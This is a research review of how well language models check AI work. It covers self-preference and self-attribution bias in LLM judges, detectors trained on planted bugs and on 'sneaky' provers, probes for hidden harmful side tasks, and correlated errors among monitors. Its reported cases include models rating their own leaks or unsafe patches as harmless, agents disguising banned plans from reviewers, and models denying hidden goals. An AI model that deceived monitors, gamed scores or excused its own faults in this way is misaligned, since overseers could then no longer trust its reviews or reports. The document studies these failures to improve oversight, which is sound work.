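*Beyond the Surface* (2025) replaced the human votes with those of three outside models. This makes large experiments cheaper, but it doesn't solve another problem, described in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually look for bias in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. A judge that got a question wrong probably doesn't know the right answer, so it will often choose a wrong one, whoever wrote it.

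As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses either wrong answer over a right one equally often, it isn't favouring itself. The table gives some of their results on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer | Chose another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% |
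| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% |

Without the control, all four models seem to have a serious bias. With it, the two small models have almost none, while the two large ones favour their own wrong answers by about 20 percentage points. (The large models made few mistakes, so each of their figures rests on only 50 to 60 questions.)

Across all their tests, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty. The remaining 10.4% is an average of positive and negative results, so it understates the problem for some models. In about a third of the tests included in that average, the judge favoured other models' wrong answers over its own.

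They also repeated the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues in which GPT-4 had seemed to favour its own summaries. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary 49% of the time, compared with 67% for other models' inferior summaries. There were only 59 such cases, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, but the result still casts doubt on the best-known evidence that a model which recognises its own work also favours it.

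### Do judges simply prefer familiar text?

Wataoka and colleagues suggested that models prefer text that is predictable to them, whether or not they wrote it. They measured predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words of a text. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

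To test this, they grouped pairs of answers by how much the two differed in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six models they could test favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. For most models, it made little difference whether one of the answers was the judge's own.

GPT-4 was not among the six, because its developer did not reveal the necessary probabilities. The explanation is therefore untested for the model with the largest measured bias. It also isn't sufficient by itself. The model oasst-pythia-12b was one of the four that favored predictable text unusually strongly, but it was also one of the three that seemed to underrate their own answers.

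Some later work fits the familiarity explanation. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment on whether models favour text by other models. It found that they favoured such text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a bias that familiarity doesn't fully explain. They asked 12 models to check work against specific requirements, such as whether a program passes a given test, so that a computer could verify every answer. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

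On a set of programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, but only about 2% of those that unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of 20. Most other judges had ratios between 1 and 2.

Stronger models may make subtler mistakes that any judge would find harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues allowed for this by comparing GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as the other model's.

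Much of what remains could be explained by a model making the same mistake as both writer and judge. If GPT-5 misreads a problem while writing a program, it may misread it the same way while judging, and its own program will then do exactly what it expects. Another model's program may fail the same test for a different reason, which GPT-5 can spot. Roytburg and colleagues control for this better, because they got similar results when they used only other models' answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's.

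To test whether familiarity explains the bias, Pombal and colleagues compared outputs with similar perplexity, using the nine judges whose probabilities they could read. Among the most predictable programs, judges still passed their own failures 1.48 times as often as other models' failures. That ratio was only 1.03 on medical advice and slightly below 1 on a test of following simple instructions. Familiarity may therefore explain most of the bias on some tasks but much less of it on code.

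The bias on code was stronger where a judge recognised its own work. The ratio was 1.88 for programs a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. Judges may favour programs they recognise, but they may also claim programs because they rate them highly. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to claim the text they rate higher.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar bias when models judged medical answers. It compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with an outside panel's ranking of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, even without knowing who had written it. This method can't show either whether a judge favors its answer because the text is familiar or because the judge has the same gaps in knowledge as the writer, since a model that holds a false medical belief will both include it in an answer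 and rank that answer highly.

### What happens when a label names the author

One way to remove familiar wording is to have models judge something that contains none of their own words. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing possible story events, characters, settings and styles. Each model repeatedly chose the 20 it considered most useful. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality and three other qualities, without knowing which model had made each one.

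Seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Once Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average advantage for a model's own selections was 0.003 points.

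When they let the bias vary between judges, they again found no significant average effect, but the bias differed by about half a point from judge to judge. Some judges may therefore have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

Chae and colleagues think the result also counts against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own selection should be the most familiar to it. This seems a weak test, since familiarity depends on how predictable the wording is, and every model chose from the same sentences. The result may instead support the explanation, because judges favoured their own medical answers, which contained their own wording and beliefs, but on average showed no bias towards their own selections of other people's sentences.

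In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of their true source. All ten judges shifted in this direction, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so by scoring selections labelled as its own higher than unlabelled ones, while GPT-5.5 scored selections labelled as another model's lower than unlabelled ones.

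In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found that models also favour whichever identity they are given. They asked GPT-4o to match good and bad words with the names "GPT" and "Gemini". It showed no clear preference when it wasn't told which model it was. It favoured GPT in 94% of its answers when told it was ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when told it was Gemini.

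Removing all signs of authorship would stop labels from affecting the scores, but it might not make reviews fair. The medical judges favoured their own answers without any labels, and showing them the models' real names reduced the bias by about 8%.

### When the rater has just done the work

A model often reviews its work in the same conversation where it produced it. For example, a programmer might ask for a patch (a proposed change to a program) and then ask whether it is safe to use. This is convenient, and it is cheaper because the model doesn't have to process all the material again.

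*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model rates the same action more favourably when it is presented as the model's own. Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference because the work and the rater stay the same and only the presentation changes. Shared ignorance and familiarity should affect both ratings equally, so neither can explain a difference between them.

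They tested ten models on four main sets of tasks:

- In the first, models fixed bugs in real software and rated whether each fix was correct. Automated tests provided the right answer.
- In the second, the software contained comments, supposedly from its maintainers, that asked for something unsafe. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked it how risky the patch was and whether to approve it.
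- In the third, models rated the risk of actions in 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them involving scam or phishing emails. The researchers had written these actions in advance.
- In the fourth, models handled a company's email and could leak confidential documents.

The models rated each action in up to three ways. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied. In the "previous turn" version, it appeared as the model's own last message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model acted and rated the action in a single reply.

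| How the model saw the patch | AUROC for telling correct patches from incorrect ones |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| As its own previous message | 0.92 |
| In the reply that contained its own patch | 0.89 |
| Another model's patch, presented in either of the last two ways | 0.99 |

When the model rated patches in a new conversation, it scored the correct patch above the incorrect one in about 99 of 100 random pairs. When it rated its own patch in the same reply, this fell to 89. Equal leniency toward all patches can't explain the drop, because adding two points to every score wouldn't change this measure, known as AUROC. Ratings rose more for incorrect patches, where accuracy matters most, than for correct ones.

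The last row rules out the possibility that this format just makes the question harder to answer, because another model's patch in the same place in the conversation caused no such problem. The effect was mostly confined to work that the model had actually produced, which suggests that the model responds in some way to having produced it.

In one of the settings, approval of the unsafe patches was five times as likely as in a new conversation. In the email test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large changes in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

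Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before answering did not consistently reduce the bias. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning didn't reduce self-preference in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may use the extra reasoning to explain away a fault as well as to find it.

These results are a problem for developers, who often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples. If other models or people wrote the examples, the reviewer will seem reliable in the test, and the developers won't discover the bias until the reviewer rates its own work. However, the experiments used short conversations and simple prompts, and only the first set of tasks had objectively right answers. Nobody knows whether the bias is larger or smaller after a model has worked on a project for several hours.

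### Why stating the author had little effect

Khullar and colleagues also showed the model a patch in a new conversation and told it that it had written the patch. On a scale of 0 to 10, these ratings were typically within half a point of those for patches attributed to another model or to nobody. This seems to contradict Chae and colleagues, who found that labels alone shifted the scores.

The two studies differ mostly in emphasis. A shift of 0.43 on a 1-to-7 scale is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a 0-to-10 scale is 5%. Chae and colleagues averaged 4,800 ratings, so they could detect a small effect reliably. Khullar and colleagues compared the effect of labels with the much larger effect of a model's own earlier turn, so the label effect looked negligible.

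The tasks also differed. Nobody can prove that a selection of story ideas deserves a 4 instead of a 5, so a label can influence the score, whereas a competent reviewer can point to the fault in an insecure patch. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility scores. Neither study used the other's material, so it is uncertain how much the type of task matters.

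### Correcting the user's mistake but not one's own

A model may have to notice mistakes in its own work without being asked to check it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. A model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when Tsui inserted the same sentence into the model's answer, as if the model had written it, the model ended its answer without correcting the mistake.

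Tsui calculated a "blind spot" for each model:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own apparent mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake but only 28% of the time after its own apparent mistake, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models, none of which used the long step-by-step reasoning that is now common.

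These models knew enough to correct the mistakes, so shared ignorance can't explain the gap. Familiarity can't explain it either, because the text was the same in both places. But unlike Khullar and colleagues, Tsui found a large effect even when the model hadn't made the mistake itself.

This is probably because Tsui did not ask the models to check anything. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, apparently because it prompted the models to reconsider. Training one model on about 5,300 examples of reasoning, many with corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Their training includes many examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Such examples are rare in the polished answers used to train ordinary chat models.

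A model may therefore fail to report its own mistakes for at least two reasons. It may not look for them unless asked, a problem that reasoning models have largely overcome. It may also rate its work too kindly when asked to check it, and longer reasoning doesn't reliably prevent that.

### What a fresh context removes

Moving the work into a new conversation removes commitment, because nothing there presents the work as the model's own earlier step. Khullar and colleagues used this as the baseline in their experiments and describe it as a relatively easy way to avoid the bias. It requires little more than processing the material a second time.

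A new conversation doesn't remove shared ignorance, because the model still has the same false beliefs. As a rough indication of how much this matters, Tsui found that models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had previously made and left uncorrected when those mistakes were shown to them in a user's message. The models may have recognised some of the others without being able to correct them. Still, a company that relied on a new conversation alone would probably have missed most of these mistakes.

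A model's work also stays familiar to it without a record of having written it, since the wording is just as predictable when the model judges the work as when it wrote it. Many of the judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* and in the study by Pombal and colleagues had no such record and still favoured their own work.

One drawback of a new conversation is that it removes the model's knowledge of the case, including any record of where it hid a fault. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own patches less accurately with the record of writing them than without it, so for ordinary mistakes the loss seems worth accepting. The researchers did not test models that had deliberately hidden a fault and so had a reason not to report it.

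## Training a detector by making fakes

The causal claim, that learning to produce fakes improves detection, can only be tested by training somebody. Several groups have trained AI systems on planted bugs or deliberately wrong answers, usually because they wanted a better detector. The typical method is a loop:

1. A producer takes a piece of sound code and plants a fault in it.
2. The training program records where the fault is and keeps the sound version.
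3. A detector trains on a mixture of faulty and sound code, and the program uses the record to correct its mistakes.
4. The producer earns a reward for faults that the detector misses, so it learns to plant harder ones.
5. The detector trains on the harder faults, and the loop repeats.

Detectors often improve in this loop, but that doesn't show that making faults teaches anyone to find them. Labelled examples are useful in themselves, and real bugs with reliable labels are scarce. The producer can label the faults it plants because it knows where they are. A program that changes code at random can supply the same labels without any skill. A skilled producer may help further by supplying harder examples. But the causal claim is true only if the detector gains something from making faults itself that it couldn't learn by studying the same examples.

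### Random bugs and chosen bugs

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) tested how much a skilled producer adds. Its system, BugLab, has two models with the same design but separate weights. The selector picks one small change to the code from a list, such as using the wrong variable. The detector locates the change and undoes it, or reports that the code is sound. The two models train against each other, as in a generative adversarial network, but here the researchers keep the detector and discard the selector.

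BugLab was trained on about 3,400 Python packages and tested on 2,374 real bugs that programmers had made and later fixed. It was also tested on the fixed versions, which probably contain no bugs.

| Source of the training bugs | Real bugs located and repaired | Fixed code correctly cleared | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of random bugs | 20.0% | 17.8% | 0.087 |
| New random bugs throughout training | 21.2% | 47.5% | 0.108 |
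| Bugs chosen by the trained selector | 24.2% | 32.9% | 0.160 |
| The same, plus harmless rewrites of the code | 26.4% | 32.6% | 0.187 |

The last column summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of bugs caught, so higher is better.

The full system repaired about a third more real bugs than a detector trained on a fixed set of random bugs. The trained selector accounted for 3.0 points of the 6.4-point gain. The rest came from a steady supply of new random bugs (1.2 points) and from rewrites that changed the code's appearance but were not meant to change its behaviour (2.2 points).

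The trained selector also made the detector more likely to flag code as buggy. The share of fixed code that it correctly labeled bug-free fell from 47.5% to 32.9%, and from 52.5% to 28.6% in a second version of BugLab with a different model design. But flagging more code doesn't explain the whole gain, because the area under the precision–recall curve also rose.

BugLab was still far from practical. When Allamanis and colleagues ran its best detector on popular packages and examined 1,000 of the warnings, only 19 pointed to real bugs. This may be partly because the selector learned to beat the detector rather than to imitate programmers. Swapped arguments made up 24% of the selector's bugs but only 12% of real ones, while wrong comparisons made up 7% of its bugs and 17% of real ones. Some of its "bugs" did not change the code's behavior, so the detector was learning to flag correct code.

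Bugs from a skilled producer were therefore better training examples than bugs planted at random, and they also made the detector better at finding bugs that people had made. But BugLab's detector never planted bugs itself, so these results can't show whether doing so would have helped it.

### Training against a misleading model

Language models can also produce the faults. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model with separate weights, the verifier, judged them. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, half of the time with correct solutions (the "helpful" role) and half with wrong ones (the "sneaky" role).

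Each round began with a new verifier, which trained on solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Every verifier started with the same weights and received the same number of solutions per problem and the same amount of training. Any improvement between rounds therefore had to come from the content of the solutions.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only in the sneaky role and counted how many training steps each needed to fool a verifier. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool. After the initial round, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4.

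This is good evidence that training on a skilled deceiver's work improves a detector that has no practice at deceiving. The later examples were more varied as well as harder, so variety may explain some of the improvement. The new provers also came from the same model family as the training provers, and a different family might make different mistakes.

A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. When they tried a different reward scheme, the sneaky and helpful solutions seem to have developed distinct styles, which would let a verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

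### Bugs that people insert

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid human programmers to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques.

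CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match CriticGPT without this training.

The improvement also carried over to mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. On code with such mistakes, human raters preferred the models' critiques to people's 63% of the time. The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT objected to an answer, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was substantial. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to.)

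Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the labels made the difference. People agree more about which critique is better when they know what the bug is, as they do with inserted bugs. CriticGPT had never inserted a bug, so its gain must have come from labelled examples and human feedback.

Some of the human reviewers, by contrast, had probably inserted bugs themselves, because OpenAI used one pool of programmers for several of these tasks. The reviewers still caught fewer bugs than the AI critics, but this is weak evidence about whether practice at inserting bugs helped, since they also wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

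CriticGPT's weakness was that it invented problems more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to include a false claim.

### One model that plants and repairs

Self-play comes closer to testing the causal claim than these studies do, because one model does both jobs. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) prompted an open model with 32 billion weights either to plant a bug in a real codebase or to repair one. Both roles used and updated the same weights.

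In the repairing role, the model received tests that specified the correct behaviour and earned 1 point if its repair passed them all and −1 if it didn't. In the planting role, its reward depended on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeeded:

reward = 1 − 1.8*s*, if 0 < *s* < 1

The model earned 0.55 points for planting a bug that a quarter of repair attempts fixed, but lost 0.35 points if three quarters of attempts fixed it. It lost 0.8 points for a valid bug that every attempt or no attempt fixed, and 1 point for an invalid bug. The model therefore did best by planting bugs that were hard but not impossible to fix.

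Self-play raised the model's success at fixing real software problems by 10.4 percentage points on one standard collection and 7.8 on a harder one. The same method worked less well when the model trained on problems that people had prepared. Rewarding the model for harder bugs worked only slightly better than rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that the success rate over a few attempts was too noisy to teach the model which bugs are hard.

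These tests measure repair rather than detection. The repairing model is told that something is wrong and what the code should do, while a reviewer has to decide whether anything is wrong.

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that many planted bugs were useless for training a model to repair them. The planting and repairing models started as copies of one base model and were trained separately. In a preliminary test, all four repair attempts failed on 47 of 63 planted bugs and all four succeeded on 3. The training method compares successful and failed attempts at the same bug, so the repairing model could learn nothing from these 50 bugs. The researchers therefore added a stronger model whose repairs the repairing model could copy, and rewarded the planting model for bugs that suited the repairing model.

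| Training | Real software problems solved | Command-line tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Copying the teacher's repairs, without self-play | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| Self-play with a teacher and selected bugs | 31.7% | 17.2% |

On the software problems, copying good repairs helped more than self-play without a teacher, but it used far more starting material (over 6,500 examples, compared with 101 tasks for the full method) and didn't help with the command-line tasks. Self-play without a teacher added 1.4 points on the software problems, about as much as one model's score typically varies between repeated evaluations (1.3 points). Wei and colleagues reported a gain of 7.8 points on the same collection with a different model, so the value of self-play evidently depends a lot on the model and the training set-up.

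### Flaws that nobody hid

People had made most of the real bugs in these tests by accident. Most software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) are also accidental, and AI systems have become very good at finding them. Finding vulnerabilities is probably the most favourable case for the transfer argument, because someone who knows how to break into programs knows which mistakes let attackers in. They can also test a suspected flaw by attacking a copy of the program. If the attack works, the flaw is real, which avoids the false alarms that made BugLab impractical.

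But this is skill at exploiting flaws, not planting them. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files from only one folder, and CriticGPT pointed out that the function's check was insecure. CriticGPT needed to know how such checks fail, but not how to get a bad one past a reviewer.

A detector's success with accidental flaws may also overstate how well it would do against a saboteur, who would try to hide the flaws. When OpenAI's programmers had to get their bugs past an AI critic, the bugs became noticeably harder to find, both for AI critics and for the research team. Trying an attack could still expose a planted vulnerability, because it tests what the code does, regardless of why the flaw is there. But it wouldn't expose a fault that gives attackers no way in, such as one that quietly corrupts a company's accounts.

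Fabricated research is deliberate from the start. In *BadScientist* (2025), an AI agent invented papers on given topics and tried to make them convincing, and three OpenAI models reviewed them. The researchers used data from a leading machine-learning conference to set a realistic standard for acceptance. A fourth model, GPT-5, separately checked for integrity concerns. This check is useful because a reviewer may notice signs of fabrication and still give the paper a good score. In that case, the transfer argument fails at its fourth premise, that the maker reports what it sees.

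*BadScientist* tests ready-made models, so it can't show what effect training would have. But unlike the tests on accidental bugs, it puts AI reviewers against an opponent trying to deceive them. Earlier work it cites had already found that AI reviewers miss critical flaws and that authors can manipulate them.

### What a model knows and what it reports

A trained detector may also notice more than it can explain. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, proposed three measurements for finding out:

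- *G* is the average quality of the model's answers.
- *D* is the quality of the answer it selects when it writes several and a version trained to judge picks the best.
- *C* is the quality of the answer selected when the model writes critiques of several answers and the one with the least severe critique wins.

Suppose a model's answers are right 50% of the time on average (G), 70% of the time when its judgement selects them (D) and 60% of the time when its critiques do (C). The gap between D and G means the model can recognise some good answers that it doesn't reliably produce. The gap between D and C suggests that its critiques leave out some of what informs its judgement. In practice, critiques did better than judgement on simple tasks, partly because a person checked whether each critique was valid. G measures skill at giving good answers, not deceptive ones, but a gap between judging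 and explaining would matter for any reviewer.

Researchers can also look for knowledge that a model doesn't report by reading its internal activity. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this with probes, which are small classifiers that take this activity as input. They trained the probes on 163,016 conversations. In half of these, the model's reply included a statement that the model had reason to know was false. The researchers then gave AI agents ordinary computing tasks and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task.

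After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" They filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. They also had each model read transcripts of its own runs and rate how suspicious each step was. The table shows results from a set of system-administration tasks, with thresholds set so that at most 1% of innocent steps were flagged.

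| Model | Harmful steps flagged by a probe | Flagged by the model reading its transcript | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 42% | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | none | 0.972 | 0.866 |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 76% | 0.991 | 0.978 |

(Here a harmful step means any step from the start of the side task onwards. Nemotron gave its highest suspicion score to slightly more than 1% of innocent steps, so no threshold met the limit.)

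The probes did better partly because they read the activity of a model that still had the secret instructions in its conversation, while the transcripts left out both the instructions and the model's reasoning. A fairer comparison is with the model's self-report. For this, the model gets the same question in the same conversation, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to admitting and denying. At the 1% limit, the best probe for each of these models also beat self-report.

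In another test, eight specially trained models denied having a hidden goal. Self-report did as well as the probes, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. The evidence was available in the models' probabilities even though their answers were denials.

Probes can reveal only what the model believes. For one of the eight models, the probe's AUROC was 0.63, apparently because the model didn't believe it had the goal during those conversations. A probe would also miss a fault that a model introduced by mistake. False alarms also accumulate over a long run. The Qwen runs averaged about 66 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, nearly half of honest runs of that length would raise at least one (1 − 0.99⁶⁶ ≈ 0.48). The true share is probably lower, because false alarms tend to cluster.

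Like CriticGPT, the probes learned from labelled examples, and their performance was still improving when Hollinsworth and colleagues had used all their data. A probe can't produce falsehoods, so its success doesn't come from practice at deceiving.

### An experiment with four copies

Researchers could isolate the effect of practice at making faults by taking four identical copies of a model and splitting each copy's training into two equal parts. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in the study by Wei and colleagues.

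| Copy | One part of its training | The other part | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Ordinary programming | Ordinary programming | The original model |
| Producer | Planting faults | Ordinary programming | Planting only |
| Detector | Ordinary programming | Finding faults | Repair only |
| Both | Planting faults | Finding faults | Self-play |

All four copies should work with the same codebases, so that they learn similar things about what sound code looks like. The two copies that learn to find faults should train on the same labelled faults, made by somebody else. Otherwise the copy that also learns to make faults could benefit from a better supply of examples, as BugLab's detector did.

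The test should use a large amount of sound code mixed with a much smaller number of faults that none of the copies has encountered, planted by a model from another developer. Each copy should review the code in a new session without knowing whether it contains a fault. The researchers should report AUROC and false-alarm rates, and repeat the training several times because a small difference could come from chance.

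If the Producer copy beats the Neither copy, learning to plant faults helps a model find them. If the Both copy beats the Detector copy, planting faults improves detection beyond what this amount of detection training achieves alone. If the AUROCs were 0.70 for Neither, 0.71 for Producer, 0.85 for Detector and 0.86 for Both, the causal claim would be true, but the effect would be too small to matter much. A company would also want a fifth copy that spent both parts of its training on finding faults, since that is the obvious alternative use of the time.

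Wei and colleagues came close to this design when they trained one version of their model only to plant bugs and another only to repair them. They tested the versions on 1,231 real software problems. Training only on planting made the model worse at repair, which counts against the idea that planting is useful practice by itself. Training only on repair was less effective than self-play.

Wei and colleagues argue that self-play did better than repair-only training partly because the model learns from proposing bugs. But the repair-only version trained on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs, while self-play kept generating new ones, so the new bugs could explain the difference. The test problems also came with descriptions of what was wrong. It is still unknown whether practice at planting bugs helps a model notice one that nobody has reported.

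## What follows for AI systems that check similar AI systems

A company that uses AI to write code has to choose a reviewer before anyone knows whether practice at planting faults makes a reviewer better at finding them. Suppose a model has written a login check that accepts expired credentials during the last minute before midnight. The company could assign the review to the same model in the same conversation, the same model in a new conversation, a model from another developer, or a checker trained on planted faults.

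| Reviewer | What it knows about the author's faults | Main weakness | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author, in the same conversation | Its own habits and what it did this time | Rates its own work too kindly | Almost none |
| A fresh copy of the author | The same habits, but not what the author did | Shares the author's false beliefs | Processing the code again |
| Another developer's model | Whatever habits the two models share | May still make many of the same mistakes | A second supplier, which sees the code |
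| A checker trained on planted faults | What the planted faults had in common | Real faults may be different | Making the faults and training on them |

If an AI reviews its own work in the same conversation and planted the fault on purpose, it knows what it hid and where, so the first three premises of the transfer argument hold trivially. The argument then depends on the fourth premise, that the maker reports what it sees. If the fault was an accident, the first premise fails because the AI didn't know it was making one. Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias also makes an AI reviewing its own work worse at judging ordinary mistakes.

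A fresh copy has no memory of the earlier conversation and no commitment to it. The third premise, that a maker's knowledge applies to other makers' fakes, is more likely to hold here than with another developer's model, because the author and the reviewer have the same habits. If someone asks the copy where it would hide a fault in a login check, it may well name the place the author chose. But if the author misunderstood how credentials expire, the copy will have the same misunderstanding.

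In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* used Claude Opus 4.8 to check other sessions of the same model. Agents running on Opus 4.8 devised training methods to correct failures such as deception in small models. Other sessions checked the agents' code beforehand and reviewed suspicious records afterwards. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score by chance, but in 8 it had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. A model can therefore catch cheating by another session of itself, but we can't tell from the 39 confirmed cases how much cheating the monitors missed. They would have missed about 10 cases if they caught 80% of the cheating, and about 156 if they caught 20%.

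Another developer's model is less likely to share the author's misunderstandings, and it has no obvious reason to protect the author. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 is lenient towards its own programs, which suggests that a different judge would catch some of what GPT-5 misses. But the third premise is weaker when the models differ, because they may hide faults in different places and so look in different places.

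Training a checker on planted faults doesn't depend on the first two premises, because the checker learns from labelled examples what a maker would learn from its own practice. But the planted faults have to resemble the real ones. The company also has to pay for the training, and probably repeat some of it when it changes the model that writes its code.

### When two checkers miss the same fakes

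The company could also use two reviewers and reject anything that either one flags. The second reviewer helps only if it catches fakes that the first one misses.

Suppose each checker misses 20% of fakes. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where *p* is the share that each checker misses and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, so three times as many fakes get through.

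| Correlation between misses | Fakes that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A second checker that missed 60% of fakes, but whose misses were independent of the first's, would also leave 12% undetected (0.2 × 0.6). A company may therefore do as well with a much weaker second checker that makes different mistakes. The drawback is more false alarms, which matter a lot when fakes are rare. If each checker flags 10% of genuine items, two independent checkers together flag 19% of them, compared with 14.5% when their false alarms correlate at 0.5.

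Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

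Using models from different companies made little difference. After allowing for other differences, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

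These figures measure how similar two models' wrong answers are, not how often the models go wrong on the same questions. A reviewer that only has to say whether code contains a fault can miss a fault only by answering no, so the relevant measure is how often two reviewers miss the same fault.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers both. It builds on a simpler formula:

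similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. In the example, unrelated checkers would both catch 64% of fakes and both miss 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Checkers whose misses correlate at 0.5 agree on 84%. Their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, the same as the correlation. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

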